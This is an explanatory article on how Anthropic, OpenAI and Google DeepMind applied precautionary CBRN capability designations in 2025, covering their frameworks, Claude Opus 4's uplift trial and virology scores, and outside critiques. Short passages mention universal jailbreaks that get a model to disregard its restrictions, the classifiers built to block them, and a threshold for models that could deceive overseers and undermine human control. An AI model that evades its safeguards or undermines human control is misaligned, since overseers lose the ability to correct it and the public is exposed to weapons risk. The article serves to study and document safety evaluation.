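# Precautionary high-risk capability designations by frontier AI developers in 2025

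## Capability thresholds and what it means not to rule one out

Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, publish rules for deciding how much protection a new model needs before its release. At several of the largest developers, these rules rest on capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability, defined in advance, at which the developer promises stronger safeguards. In 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each released models under stronger safeguards because they could not rule out that the models had reached the threshold, although they had not confirmed it. Their main concern was that a model might help people with little training make biological weapons.

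In a precautionary designation, the developer treats a model as having crossed a capability threshold while admitting that it does not know whether it has. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4, which reports the company's tests of the model, describes one example. Anthropic had not determined that the model passed the threshold, but it wrote that it "cannot clearly rule out" the risk, so it applied the stronger measures as "a precautionary, provisional action".

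Capability thresholds let developers reserve the strongest protections for models that may need them. Filters that screen conversations for weapons-related content add computing costs and sometimes block legitimate scientists. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) estimated that the company's higher security standard would need roughly 5 to 10 percent of all employees working on security or something close to it, and argued for safeguards in proportion to risk. A developer sets a threshold for when protection must increase and lists the safeguards required at that point. Fixing both in advance makes it harder for the company to change the requirements in the weeks before a launch.

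The thresholds focus mainly on biology because other routes to mass casualties are harder. OpenAI's *deep research system card* describes chemical and biological threats as the area of catastrophic risk with the lowest barriers to entry, whereas a nuclear weapon needs fissile material, which governments control tightly. The thresholds concern novices because a model that can make up for missing training increases the number of people able to attempt an attack, while a trained virologist gains little from a model that explains virology. Anthropic saw no clear reason to expect defences to improve at the same pace.

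### The three frameworks in mid-2025

The designations of mid-2025 fell under the texts summarised here. Anthropic's policy was at version 2.2, in effect from 14 May 2025. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) reached its second version on 15 April, and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) reached its second on 4 February. Google revised its thresholds in September 2025, and Anthropic had moved to version 3.4 by July 2026. CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.

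| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name of the threshold | CBRN-3 | High capability, biological and chemical | CBRN uplift 1, a "Critical Capability Level" (CCL) |
| Who receives the help | People with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree | "Novices": anyone with a basic relevant technical background | A "low-resourced actor" |
| What the help achieves | Creating or obtaining CBRN weapons, and deploying them | Creating known biological or chemical threats | A substantial increase in the ability to cause a mass casualty event |
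| Compared with | Online resources of 2023 | Tools available in 2021 | Using no generative AI |
| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The chief executive or a delegate | Internal councils, such as the AGI Safety Council |

All three thresholds measure uplift, the increase in what a person can achieve with the model over some baseline without it. The baselines, given in the comparison row, are in the past or in a world without chatbots, so a model can cross a threshold even if a rival's product already gives the same help. Anthropic concedes in a footnote that the comparison with 2023 is hard to make in practice.

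OpenAI's threshold above High, called Critical, covers a model that could let an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or could create a biological threat from start to finish without human intervention. (Google's term "Critical Capability Level" is unrelated.) Anthropic's next threshold, CBRN-4, concerns substantial help to state weapons programmes. None of the 2025 cases depended on these upper levels.

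None of the three frameworks requires anyone outside the company to approve a decision. At Anthropic, one team tests the model and writes a report, another criticises the report, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decide. Before going ahead, they share the decision with the board and with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group of internal leaders reviews the evidence and makes recommendations. The company's leadership appoints the group's members and can decide without the group, although a board committee can review the decision and the board can reverse it.

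### What each developer must do short of proof

To rule out a capability threshold, Anthropic's testers must map the likely routes to harm, produce strong evidence that the model lacks the skills those routes need, try hard to elicit those skills, and forecast whether further work would bring them out later. This full testing is required when a model is notably more capable than the last one fully tested, meaning the equivalent of a fourfold increase in effective computing power, or when six months of improvements in fine-tuning and prompting have accumulated. If the testing rules out the threshold, the model stays under the default protections, ASL-2. Otherwise, Anthropic commits that "we will act as though the model has surpassed the Capability Threshold". It must then apply ASL-3, the deployment and security protections meant for models past CBRN-3, and check that the model does not need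 the level above.

Anthropic's policy therefore requires a precautionary designation when the company lacks the evidence to rule a threshold out. In a footnote to the clause, Anthropic warns of a possibly "substantial period" in which models are not demonstrably close to the threshold but it still cannot rule out the risk to its satisfaction. When it announced the protections for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic described the duty as covering any model not yet shown to be "sufficiently far below" a threshold, without specifying how far that is. An earlier version of the policy used a sixfold buffer, which Anthropic dropped, saying that the science of evaluation could not yet support a precise figure.

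In the same announcement, Anthropic says more loosely that the policy "allows us to err on the side of caution" and use a higher standard than the company is sure it needs. Under the stricter statement, Anthropic must upgrade when it has tried and failed to show that a model is safe enough. Under the looser one, it may upgrade before it has finished trying. It can be hard for outsiders to tell which has happened.

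OpenAI's framework has no counterpart to the "act as though" clause. Every covered model goes through automated tests with preset cutoffs, and the Safety Advisory Group reviews the results. If the scores stay below the cutoffs, the group may conclude that the model is not High. Otherwise it can find that the model has crossed the High threshold, or ask for deeper research. The framework has no rule for cases that the deeper research leaves unsettled. The finding "reflects holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence", which allows a precautionary High designation but does not require one. When a system "appears likely to cross a capability threshold", OpenAI commits to starting work on safeguards even without a formal determination, but this does not commit it to releasing the model under them.

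Google DeepMind's tests include an alert threshold below each CCL, a score that signals that the model may reach the CCL before the next round of testing. When a model reaches the alert threshold, the company assesses how close it is to the CCL and draws up a response plan, which one or more internal councils must approve. The plan may delay release until adequate protections exist, or may only require more testing if the model still seems far from the CCL. The company cannot generally release a model that has reached a CCL until a governance body accepts a safety case, which Google DeepMind's *Updating the Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) defines as an assessable argument that the company has reduced severe risks to an acceptable level. The framework is less explicit about a model that has passed the alert threshold but may or may not have reached the CCL. A model reaches the threshold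 for deceiving its overseers when the company "cannot rule out" that it could significantly undermine human control, but the biological threshold has no such wording.

The companies set all these commitments themselves, and each kept some freedom to weaken them. Anthropic might lower its required safeguards if a competitor passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection. OpenAI reserved a similar right, provided it said so publicly and stayed more protective than the competitor. Whether Google DeepMind adopts its protocols depends partly on whether others adopt similar ones.

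### Cleared, undecided, confirmed

A rule-out evaluation is a test on which a poor result shows that a model lies below the capability threshold. For example, a developer that wants to know whether its model could coach a beginner through opening a bank safe might start with a written quiz about locks. A model that gets only 30 of 100 questions right cannot coach anybody, so the developer can rule out that capability.

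A model that scores 95 on the quiz has shown only that it knows about locks. To test whether it helps people open safes, the developer recruits forty beginners, gives each of them a real safe, and lets half use the model while the other half have only a search engine. If fifteen of the twenty with the model open the safe and only one of the others does, the model has crossed the threshold. A harder test like this, on which a strong result shows that a model has crossed, is called a rule-in evaluation. If the result is only four against one, or the developer has not yet run the trial, the model is undecided. Its quiz score is too high to rule the capability out, and the developer has no trial result strong enough to confirm it.

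The tests are asymmetric by design. The quiz checks something the dangerous work requires, so failing it is strong evidence that a model lacks the capability, while passing is only weak evidence that the model has it. The trial is nearly the opposite, with success more informative than failure, because beginners can fail for reasons unrelated to the model. As models improve, they pass more quizzes, but convincing trials remain slow and expensive, so there are more models for which developers can neither confirm the capability nor rule it out. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) notes that determining a model's status takes longer the closer the model is to a threshold.

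Some tests have one score for ruling a threshold out and a higher one for ruling it in. Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card* describes a long virology exercise on which a score below 50 percent would have ruled out the ASL-3 threshold and a score above 80 percent would have ruled it in. The model scored 69.7 percent under the most conservative scoring. Anthropic concluded that this test alone could not settle whether the model had reached the threshold.

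A poor test result can rule out a high-risk capability only if the testers gave the model a fair chance to do well. Developers therefore often test a helpful-only model, a version trained to answer even unsafe requests, and give it tools, careful prompts and repeated attempts. Even so, OpenAI treats any such result as a lower bound on what the model could do when other people use it.

### The kinds of test

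The easiest tests to run are sets of questions. The best known is the Virology Capabilities Test from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, whose questions combine text with images and cover how to troubleshoot laboratory experiments. OpenAI used 350 of the questions, each with one correct choice, and reported an average human score of 40 percent. A version of its deep research system without the final safety training scored 62 percent. Anthropic used a stricter format in which the model must pick every correct statement and no wrong one. It set its mark at consistent expert-level performance across all subfields of virology, a breadth that the human experts did not show. By early 2025 the test could rule out high-risk capability in hardly any frontier model, since even GPT-4o, a model from 2024, scored above the human average on OpenAI's version.

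The format of a test can change how a model compares with experts. OpenAI took 108 multiple-choice questions about faulty laboratory protocols and had models write out the correction instead. Nineteen scientists with doctorates provided the baseline, with a median score of 42 percent and a consensus score of 54 percent. Deep research scored 28 percent. Judged on this result alone, the system is well below an expert, although the virology result alone would place it above one.

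In agent tasks, a model carries out a chain of work with software tools. One example is the virology exercise on which Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 69.7 percent. SecureBio and the consultancy Deloitte helped to build it, and its 13 parts cover the design of a workflow and the laboratory protocols. Such a test comes closer to the real difficulty of getting many steps right in a row, although it still happens entirely on a computer.

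In expert red-teaming, specialists question the model at length and judge how useful its answers would be to an attacker. Deloitte's experts spent three days testing Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then reported whether releasing it without ASL-3 protections would meaningfully raise the risk. They had no pass mark to apply. They found that the model was sometimes more accurate than its predecessor but still made errors that would have stopped a real attempt. Red-teaming catches things that no set of questions anticipates, but its results depend on who the experts are. In Anthropic's account, some experts emphasized the number of critical failures, while others emphasized the model's progress.

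In a written-plan uplift trial of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic gave ordinary participants 12 hours over two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, the other also had a version of the model without safeguards, and Deloitte graded the plans. Outside participants averaged 24 percent without the model and 50 percent with it, while Anthropic's own staff averaged 27 and 57 percent. Anthropic had decided in advance that an average of 80 percent would indicate ASL-3 capability, and it regarded scores below 50 percent as evidence that several key steps were wrong. The result was inconclusive on that scale. Anthropic relied on the ratio between the groups' scores, about 2.1, which was below the 2.8 it had judged acceptable in its threat analysis. However, it had derived the 2.8 figure for a real-world trial, not a written exercise. Scores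 also varied widely, by about 20 points either way in the groups with the model. One participant scored 91 percent, though every plan contained at least one critical failure.

Few developers ran trials of this type. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (July 2025), which compares seven developers, lists one trial for Anthropic and none for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, DeepSeek or Zhipu AI.

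A written plan cannot show whether a novice has the practical skill to carry it out. Biologists call this skill tacit knowledge; it comes from practice and is missing from written protocols. Anthropic acknowledged that it was not sure how much tacit knowledge matters compared with book knowledge. Wet-lab trials test this directly by having people carry out harmless stand-in tasks in a physical laboratory, with or without a model. OpenAI lists such studies among the deeper investigations it may use to check its automated tests. The companies made their first decisions before these trials had produced results, which are covered in the section "Laboratory trials of whether models help novices".

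### The warnings of February to June 2025

Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 under ASL-2, having concluded that it was sufficiently far from the CBRN-3 threshold. The automated tests only partly supported that conclusion. The model scored above the human baseline on SecureBio's virology questions, as its predecessor had, and the 13-part exercise was inconclusive. A set of 33 questions about biological weapons was more reassuring, since the model matched or beat experts on 17, below the test's threshold of 27. Anthropic relied heavily on the human trials and on red-teamers, who kept finding mistakes that would have made a real project fail. The two internal teams needed several extra rounds of debate over the evidence. Anthropic also forecast "a substantial probability that our next model may require ASL-3 safeguards".

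After the launch, but before it had the evidence on Claude Opus 4, Anthropic decided to put the stronger protections on its next most advanced model whether or not testing had shown a need for them. It wanted the protections ready before they were needed, and it expected to have to improve them through use.

OpenAI issued its own warning in the same month, with deep research, a system that browses the web and writes long reports. The company wrote that several biology tests indicated its models were "on the cusp of being able to meaningfully help novices create known biological threats". It expected them to cross that line in the near future, but still rated the system Medium. Outside experts had judged that it would not fully enable the average novice, and OpenAI's tests showed that it mainly helped people who were already experts.

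OpenAI assigned that rating under the first version of its Preparedness Framework, when it graded a model's risk after safeguards and could release nothing above Medium. Under Version 2, it grades the capability itself, then separately judges whether the safeguards are good enough. It can therefore release a High model with adequate safeguards, which makes a cautious rating much easier to accept.

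In April, o3 and o4-mini became the first models to go through the new procedure. OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini system card* places both below High and repeats the "on the cusp" passage almost word for word. In one sign of the narrowing gap, OpenAI noted that its long-form questions on the stages of making a biological threat were reaching saturation, meaning that models did so well on them that the scores no longer showed differences between them.

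On 18 June, about a month after Anthropic had activated ASL-3, OpenAI announced that it expected upcoming models to reach High in biology. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) says that the assessments behind this forecast rest on "hard-to-test assumptions" about how someone would make a weapon, and that they cannot definitively predict real misuse. OpenAI therefore concluded that it should act early. It considered it unacceptable to wait for an attack before deciding how much protection was enough, and it was putting safeguards in place while its wet-lab studies were still to come. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, told the news site Axios that he expected some successors of o3 to reach High, SiliconANGLE (2025) reported. He set a standard of "near perfection" for the safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk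 are imminent* (2025). OpenAI had already built first versions of them into o3, which it still placed below High.

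## Claude Opus 4: the evidence behind Anthropic's decision

On 22 May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 protections and the less capable Claude Sonnet 4 under ASL-2 protections. Every earlier Claude model had launched under ASL-2.

Anthropic chose ASL-3 for its next top model before it knew the model's test results, because it wanted the protections ready early and expected to improve them in use. Both reasons would have applied even to a harmless model, so Anthropic, which was still testing Opus 4 at launch, wrote that it might remove or adjust the protections if it concluded that the model had not passed the threshold.

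In the system card, Anthropic instead attributes the decision to tests that could not conclusively rule out ASL-3 capabilities. Both accounts can be true if the company had planned to use ASL-3 protections and then found nothing in the results to justify dropping the plan. If Opus 4 was going to get those protections anyway, its tests had to show only that it did not need the stricter ASL-4 protections. Sonnet 4's protections were the ones that really depended on the results.

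Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, explained the decision to TIME at the launch, saying he wanted to "bias towards caution" whenever the company could not rule out that a model would help a novice terrorist (Perrigo, *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*). He said Anthropic's modelling suggested that someone might be able to synthesise "something like COVID or a more dangerous version of the flu", but he did not claim to know that Opus 4 was dangerous. Anthropic used more subdued language in the card, describing better biology knowledge in specific areas, better tool use, and "mixed performance on dangerous bioweapons-related knowledge".

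### What Anthropic tested

Anthropic tested several snapshots of each model, taken at different points in training. Some had gone through the usual safety training and others were helpful-only versions. Different snapshots did best in different areas, so Anthropic included the scores of all of them in the report to its decision-makers. The published figures mostly describe the final models, so the decision-makers may have seen higher scores. Anthropic withheld some thresholds and results that it considered too sensitive to publish, but shared the full assessment with its outside testers.

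Anthropic's own tests covered only biology. It relied on analyses by the British and American AI safety institutes for chemical weapons, and on the National Nuclear Security Administration, part of the US Department of Energy, for nuclear and radiological weapons. Anthropic does not publish the nuclear and radiological results. ASL-3 concerns all CBRN weapons, but the public evidence for applying it to Opus 4 is about biology.

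These are the tests that Anthropic used for the ASL-3 threshold:

| Test | Anthropic's mark | Opus 4 | Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written-plan uplift trial | Up to 2.8 times the control score: acceptable. From 5 times: significant added risk | 2.53 times | 1.70 times |
| Expert red-teaming | None fixed | Substantially more risk in parts of the pathway | Some improvement, too little to increase harm |
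| Long virology task 1 | Below 0.50 rules out, above 0.80 rules in | 0.83 | 0.55 |
| Long virology task 2 | Same | 0.72 | 0.635 |
| Virology questions with images | Expert average of 22.1% | Above | Above |
| Bioweapons knowledge questions | 27 of 33 | 17 | 17 |
| DNA-synthesis screening test | One complete success | None | None |
| LAB-Bench, four parts | Human level on all four | Human level on three | Near human level |

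### The uplift trial

Anthropic recruited participants through two contractors, SepalAI and Mercor, for groups of 8 to 10 people. Each participant had up to two days to draft a full plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had basic internet resources. A second group also had Opus 4, and a third had an early snapshot of Sonnet 4, both with safeguards removed. Participants in these two groups could turn on the model's longer reasoning mode and research tool but received no coaching in either. Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric covering the key steps.

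The control group averaged 25 percent, with a stated error of 13 points either way. The Opus 4 group averaged 63 percent, again plus or minus 13, and the Sonnet 4 group 42 percent, plus or minus 11. Dividing by the control score gives the uplift: 2.53 for Opus 4 and 1.70 for Sonnet 4. (The rounded averages give 2.52 and 1.68; Anthropic presumably divided the unrounded ones.)

Opus 4's ratio was therefore below 2.8, the level up to which Anthropic had judged the risk acceptable in its threat analysis. In February, the company had treated a ratio of 2.1, also below 2.8, as evidence for clearing Claude 3.7 Sonnet. This time, without having set a margin in advance, it judged the result "sufficiently close that we are unable to rule out ASL-3".

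The arithmetic supports the caution. The ratio would have reached 2.8 if the Opus 4 group had averaged 70 percent instead of 63, or if the control group had averaged 22.5 percent instead of 25. The groups were so small that two or three weaker plans among the controls could have lowered their average by that much.

The uncertainty in the ratio depends on what "± 13%" means, which Anthropic does not explain. If it is the possible error in each average, the true scores could be as close as 50 and 38 percent, a ratio of 1.3, or as far apart as 76 and 12 percent, a ratio of 6.3. The first would mean almost no uplift, and the second would be well above the threshold for significant added risk. If the figure instead describes how much individual participants differed, the averages are more reliable. For groups of nine, a rough 95 percent interval for the Opus 4 ratio would then be about 1.75 to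 3.6.

The second reading would explain why Anthropic treated the two models differently. On the same assumptions, the interval for Sonnet 4 runs from about 1.2 to 2.5, entirely below the acceptable line, while the interval for Opus 4 extends well above it. On the first reading, Sonnet 4 could be as high as 4.4, and the trial does not establish that either model is below the line. Anthropic published no such calculation, so it is unclear whether it reasoned this way.

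The upper mark was five times the control score of 25 percent, or 125 percent. If a plan cannot score more than 100 percent, the largest possible ratio was 4, and no model could have reached the level that Anthropic associated with significant added risk. Ho and Berg (2025) pointed this out in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI. They acknowledged that the mark could make sense if scores can exceed 100 percent, but Anthropic published neither the rubric nor the range of possible scores. Stein-Perlman (2025), in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, called the trial's thresholds "absurd".

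The fivefold threshold probably looks odd because of where it came from. Like the 2.8-fold threshold, it came from Anthropic's analysis of a real-world trial, where a novice's chance of success might rise fivefold from 1% to 5%. Anthropic then applied both multiples to a written exercise in which people without the model already earn a quarter of the marks, so a fivefold increase would exceed full marks.

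Anthropic described this as conservative, because a plan on paper leaves out hands-on skill, access to materials and the attacker's persistence. That is partly reasonable, since help with a plan should overstate help with the whole project, but an average score behaves differently from a chance of success. If a project had just two steps, and each group's average score were its chance of getting each step right, the control group would get both right about 6 percent of the time and the Opus 4 group about 40 percent, a ratio of more than 6. Real projects are much more complicated, and the example only shows that a ratio of 2.5 in scores could correspond to a much larger ratio in successes, or to no successes in either group if some other step always fails.

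Anthropic also expressed the upper mark as a "raw uplift" of at least 0.8, but did not define the term. Ho and Berg guessed that it means the gain divided by the assisted group's score. Their guess fits, because a raw uplift of 0.8 then equals a ratio of 5, but the mark is just as unreachable in this form, and Opus 4 would score 0.60. They thought plain subtraction would be more natural, but that gives Opus 4 a raw uplift of 0.38, and the assisted group would have to score an impossible 105 percent to reach the mark. "Raw uplift" could also be a loose name for the assisted group's average score. Anthropic had registered before the February trial that an average of 80 percent in that group would indicate ASL-3 capability. A model could reach that score, and Opus 4 was 17 points short.

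Deloitte updated its rubric after the February trial, which makes the two trials harder to compare. Under the new version, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's uplift ratio fell from about 2.1 to 1.53, so the step up to Opus 4 is larger than the published ratios of 2.1 and 2.53 suggest. But Anthropic left the acceptable limit at 2.8. If the old rubric would have raised Opus 4's ratio in the same proportion, the model would have scored about 3.5 and exceeded the limit. This can't be checked from the published figures, and the proportion may not carry over between models. Still, the new rubric moved Claude 3.7 Sonnet's ratio by more than half a point, while Opus 4 was about a quarter of a point under the limit.

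Every participant's plan in the trial, with or without Claude, had at least one critical failure. Anthropic's later *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) reports that the groups with Claude 4 models had substantially fewer such failures. So Claude improved the plans without making any of them workable. Anthropic did not know how such a gain would translate to a laboratory and relied on a probabilistic model for its best estimate. Its only laboratory evidence at that point was a 2024 pilot with eight people, which had shown no uplift.

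### The virology tasks

Opus 4 crossed Anthropic's cutoff for ruling the capability in on one test. By May, the long virology exercise that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had taken existed in two versions, which another firm, Signature Science, had helped develop. Anthropic kept its February cutoffs of 50 percent for ruling the ASL-3 threshold out and 80 percent for ruling it in.

Opus 4 scored 0.83 on the first task and 0.72 on the second. Anthropic wrote that these results increased its level of concern, but it did not mention that 0.83 lies in the rule-in zone or explain why a rule-in score did not settle the matter. It could reasonably have answered that the second task was still undecided, that the test involves no physical work, and that few people would want a single automated score to decide whether a model can help make a weapon. But if a score above 80 percent does not rule the capability in,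 the purpose of that threshold is unclear. "Cannot rule out" is also a rather mild description of a score in the rule-in zone.

The scoring method favored the model. Anthropic reports the first score as the best of five attempts and the second as "pass@5", which normally counts one success in five tries as a pass. This is sensible if an attacker can tell a good attempt from a bad one. On a different biology test in the same card, Anthropic declined to use the best of many attempts because an attacker could not tell which answers were right. The beginners ASL-3 is concerned with would presumably have the same difficulty here.

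Most of the improvement over earlier models came from the part of the tasks that involved designing molecular sequences. The laboratory protocols, which are closer to the practical problems a novice would face, accounted for less of the gain.

### The question sets and the screening test

The remaining automated tests provide little evidence about how Opus 4 differs from its predecessors. SecureBio's virology questions were already no longer useful for ruling anything out. Anthropic now set the threshold at the experts' average of 22.1 percent, which is lower than its February requirement of consistent expert-level performance across all subfields. All the recent Claude models scored above the new threshold. Sonnet 4 did slightly worse than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Opus 4 did slightly better.

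Anthropic called the test saturated for this reason. Ho and Berg thought this was probably a mistake, because the highest score so far, 43.8 percent by OpenAI's o3, left plenty of room to improve. The disagreement is partly about what "saturated" means. A test on which every new model beats the experts can still be used to compare models' knowledge, even though it can no longer show that a model is safe.

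By contrast, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 fell short of the threshold on 33 questions about biological weapons. Each did better than experts with doctorates on 17 questions, and the threshold was 27. Two earlier models had scored 18. Deloitte staff wrote the questions, and in the summer of 2024 Anthropic collected answers from novices, people with degrees in the field and the experts. Outside experts graded the models' answers by hand.

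The high threshold makes this result less reassuring. A model that beats experts on 17 of 33 questions is already about as good as an expert on this material. To reach 27, it would have to match or beat them on more than 80 percent. Yet the threat is a novice with a capable adviser, and an expert-level adviser would seem to be enough. Stein-Perlman also called this threshold "absurd". Anthropic itself did not put much trust in the test, and described its scoring as unreliable because people did the grading.

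The result is even harder to interpret because the questions are private. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, compared the card with a reporting standard that all three had helped to write. They could not tell whether this test involves recalling facts or planning, or whether a good answer is a broad summary or a precise technical one. They suggested publishing one example with the sensitive parts redacted.

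LAB-Bench is a public set of questions about laboratory research from the organisation FutureHouse. Opus 4 reached human level on three of the four parts that Anthropic used, covering protocols, DNA sequences and cloning, but fell far short on the fourth, reading scientific figures. It therefore stayed below the threshold, which required human level on all four. Anthropic had given the models no search or bioinformatics tools for this test. In February it had also declared the benchmark saturated and no longer valid for ruling out ASL-3. Stein-Perlman noticed that Anthropic applied the old threshold again in the new card without mentioning its February statement.

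The screening test, also from SecureBio, concerns the checks that DNA-synthesis companies run on orders. It covers ten pathogens, and a model reaches the threshold by completing the whole task for any one of them. All the models completed parts of the task, but none, including the two new ones, completed all of it. This was the clearest negative result among the automated tests.

### What the red-teamers found

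Deloitte's biosecurity specialists questioned Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 over three days, using standard and helpful-only versions of each. They reported that Opus 4 substantially increased risk in certain steps toward a weapon. Its answers were more accurate and complete in some areas but still poor in other important ones. Sonnet 4 had improved in some areas, but the specialists did not think it had improved enough to increase harm. Several of Anthropic's outside testers said that Opus 4 performed "qualitatively differently" from any model they had tested before.

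Both models still made critical errors. In February Anthropic had written that such errors would have prevented real-world success, but in May it wrote that they would have done so "for many actors". It did not comment on the change. The later wording does not rule out that some people might recognise the errors and work around them.

These reports probably influenced the decision considerably, since the other tests were so inconclusive. They are also the hardest evidence for an outsider to assess, because Anthropic did not publish them, say how many specialists were involved, or give examples of what had changed. Small panels seem to have remained the norm. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of a later Anthropic model, says that the expert tests behind the decision on that model may have involved fewer than ten experts.

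### Ruling out the next level

Anthropic also had to show that Opus 4 did not need ASL-4, the level for models that could substantially help a state weapons programme, for instance to design new weapons. It used three tests and concluded that Opus 4 was still far from the threshold.

One test was a set of "creative biology" questions from SecureBio about unusual ways of engineering harmless organisms. Opus 4 averaged 0.45, compared with 0.41 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 0.37 for Sonnet 4, with errors of 0.08 to 0.10. There was no human baseline yet, though SecureBio expected experts to score only about 10 percent. With no pass mark, Anthropic treated a score similar to the previous model's as weak evidence that little had changed. It warned that such comparisons can have a "frog-boiling effect", in which small increases make it easy to miss that a model has crossed an important line, and it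 did not count the test as strong evidence.

The company Faculty.ai helped build six computational tasks on analysing and engineering pathogens. All the models scored clearly below the lower threshold on four of them, but a substantial share of the answers scored above it on the other two. Anthropic discounted some high scores because the models could find answers in the literature or remember them from training, and the test was supposed to measure work on new problems.

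Finally, one specialist in bioengineering and biosecurity spent two days with helpful-only versions and found that Opus 4 gave some help in at least one place, but was about as capable as Claude 3.7 Sonnet overall. The case against ASL-4 therefore depends on fairly limited tests, but their results agree, and none shows the jump over the previous model that appeared in the uplift trial and the virology tasks.

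### Why Sonnet 4 stayed at ASL-2

Sonnet 4 scored 0.55 and 0.635 on the virology tasks. Under Anthropic's own rule, both scores call for additional evaluation. Anthropic nevertheless wrote in its report on the ASL-3 protections that the model's improvements "did not approach the ASL-3 thresholds of concern". In the card, it correctly said that Sonnet 4 remained below the rule-in mark. Clearing a model, however, requires scores below the rule-out mark, and Sonnet 4 was above that mark on both tasks.

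The other automated tests do not fill the gap very well. Sonnet 4 beat the experts on the virology questions. Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 both scored 17 out of 33 on the weapons knowledge test, which Anthropic considered unreliable. The company had already stopped using LAB-Bench for this purpose. The only other test is the screening test, which Opus 4 also failed.

The evidence from people separates Sonnet 4 from Opus 4. Sonnet 4 raised participants' scores by a factor of 1.70, clearly less than Opus 4 did and only a little more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 1.53. Deloitte's specialists also found it similar to Claude 3.7 Sonnet and clearly below Opus 4. Anthropic had cleared Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February, also with an inconclusive virology score, so clearing Sonnet 4, which performed similarly, was at least consistent.

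This argument has two weaknesses. First, the participants had used an early snapshot of Sonnet 4 that Anthropic thought was probably less capable than the released model. The company planned more testing but did not expect it to change the decision. Second, the argument relies on comparisons with other models. Stein-Perlman objected that being weaker than Opus 4 does not show that Sonnet 4 lacks dangerous capabilities, and that Anthropic never said which tests had decided the matter. Comparing Sonnet 4 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet raises a problem that Anthropic itself had described when discussing the creative biology questions. If each model needs only to resemble the last one, small improvements can add up to pass a threshold without any single model triggering it.

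Reed and colleagues credited Anthropic with publishing a threshold for each test, which OpenAI and Google DeepMind had not done in the reports the researchers compared. But Anthropic did not explain how the results combine, or what pattern of scores would have led to a different conclusion. Reed and colleagues accepted that developers may have good reasons to judge the evidence as a whole rather than by a fixed formula, but asked them to publish beforehand some indication of what evidence would signal a higher risk than expected. This would have been especially useful for Sonnet 4, because readers could then have seen how close a score of 0.55 on a virology task was to being a concern.

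The policy calls for strong evidence that a model lacks the relevant skills, but the evidence Anthropic published comes closer to showing that Sonnet 4 had not improved much. None of this shows that Sonnet 4 was dangerous, and the human evidence, which is the most direct, was fairly favourable to it.

### Epoch AI's assessment

Ho and Berg published their analysis on 13 June, three weeks after the launch, in a wider review of how developers test for biological risk. They concluded that the existing tests did not provide strong evidence that language models can enable amateurs to develop biological weapons, but they thought Anthropic was "largely justified" in activating ASL-3.

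The two judgments are consistent because only poor scores on such tests are informative. By mid-2025 models were getting high scores, so the tests offered much less reassurance and no conclusive evidence in its place. Ho and Berg gave some extra weight to the virology questions, which SecureBio had designed to test practical troubleshooting that is hard to look up. Even there, they were wary of inferring from a question-and-answer test that a model would really help amateurs.

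Ho and Berg also considered the strongest reasons for doubting that a chatbot's help could be decisive. One is that the work takes physical skill, the part of tacit knowledge that written tests do not measure. Another is that making a virus requires a well-equipped laboratory, which is expensive and hard to set up unnoticed. They accepted that Anthropic's tests barely addressed either obstacle. But they thought sceptics may overstate the importance of physical skill, since virologists do not seem to rank it well above other obstacles. They also thought that quite a lot of people already have access to laboratories. The objections therefore left the risk uncertain but did not rule it out.

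Their agreement with Anthropic was therefore limited. They wrote that so little had been published about the private tests that outsiders could do little more than trust the results. They added that developers have an incentive to test too lightly or report too little, because a finding of risk brings extra safeguards and friction. That incentive would lead a company to clear its models, so it gives little reason to doubt the decision on Opus 4, which went against Anthropic's commercial interest. It gives more reason to want a fuller explanation of the decision on Sonnet 4.

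## What Anthropic's ASL-3 protections changed and how they were received

When Anthropic chose ASL-3 for Opus 4, it committed to making the model hard to misuse through Anthropic's products and to making its weights, the numbers a model learns in training, hard to steal. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model on other computers without Anthropic's filters and monitoring. Sonnet 4, under ASL-2, relied mainly on training to refuse dangerous requests and on defences against opportunistic theft.

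### Protections against misuse

Users can get around refusal training with jailbreaks, prompts that lead a model to disregard its restrictions. Anthropic aimed its new measures at universal jailbreaks, which work on many questions in the same field. According to Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), a non-expert trying to make a weapon would need dozens of answers over weeks or months, so a jailbreak that worked only once would be of little help. For the same reason, Anthropic did not try to stop the model from giving single facts that are easy to find elsewhere.

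The main addition was a set of Constitutional Classifiers, separate language models that read prompts and answers in real time and can block an answer. Anthropic started from a written "constitution" that sorts uses of the model into prohibited ones, clearly harmless ones, and a middle group that may be legitimate but relates to weapons work. It used this document to generate artificial conversations of all three kinds, then trained the classifiers on them.

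At launch the classifiers covered only biological weapons, though Anthropic was considering extending them to some other CBRN threats. Kaplan told Perrigo that Anthropic was not trying to block every misuse involving biological weapons that could kill people without causing a pandemic.

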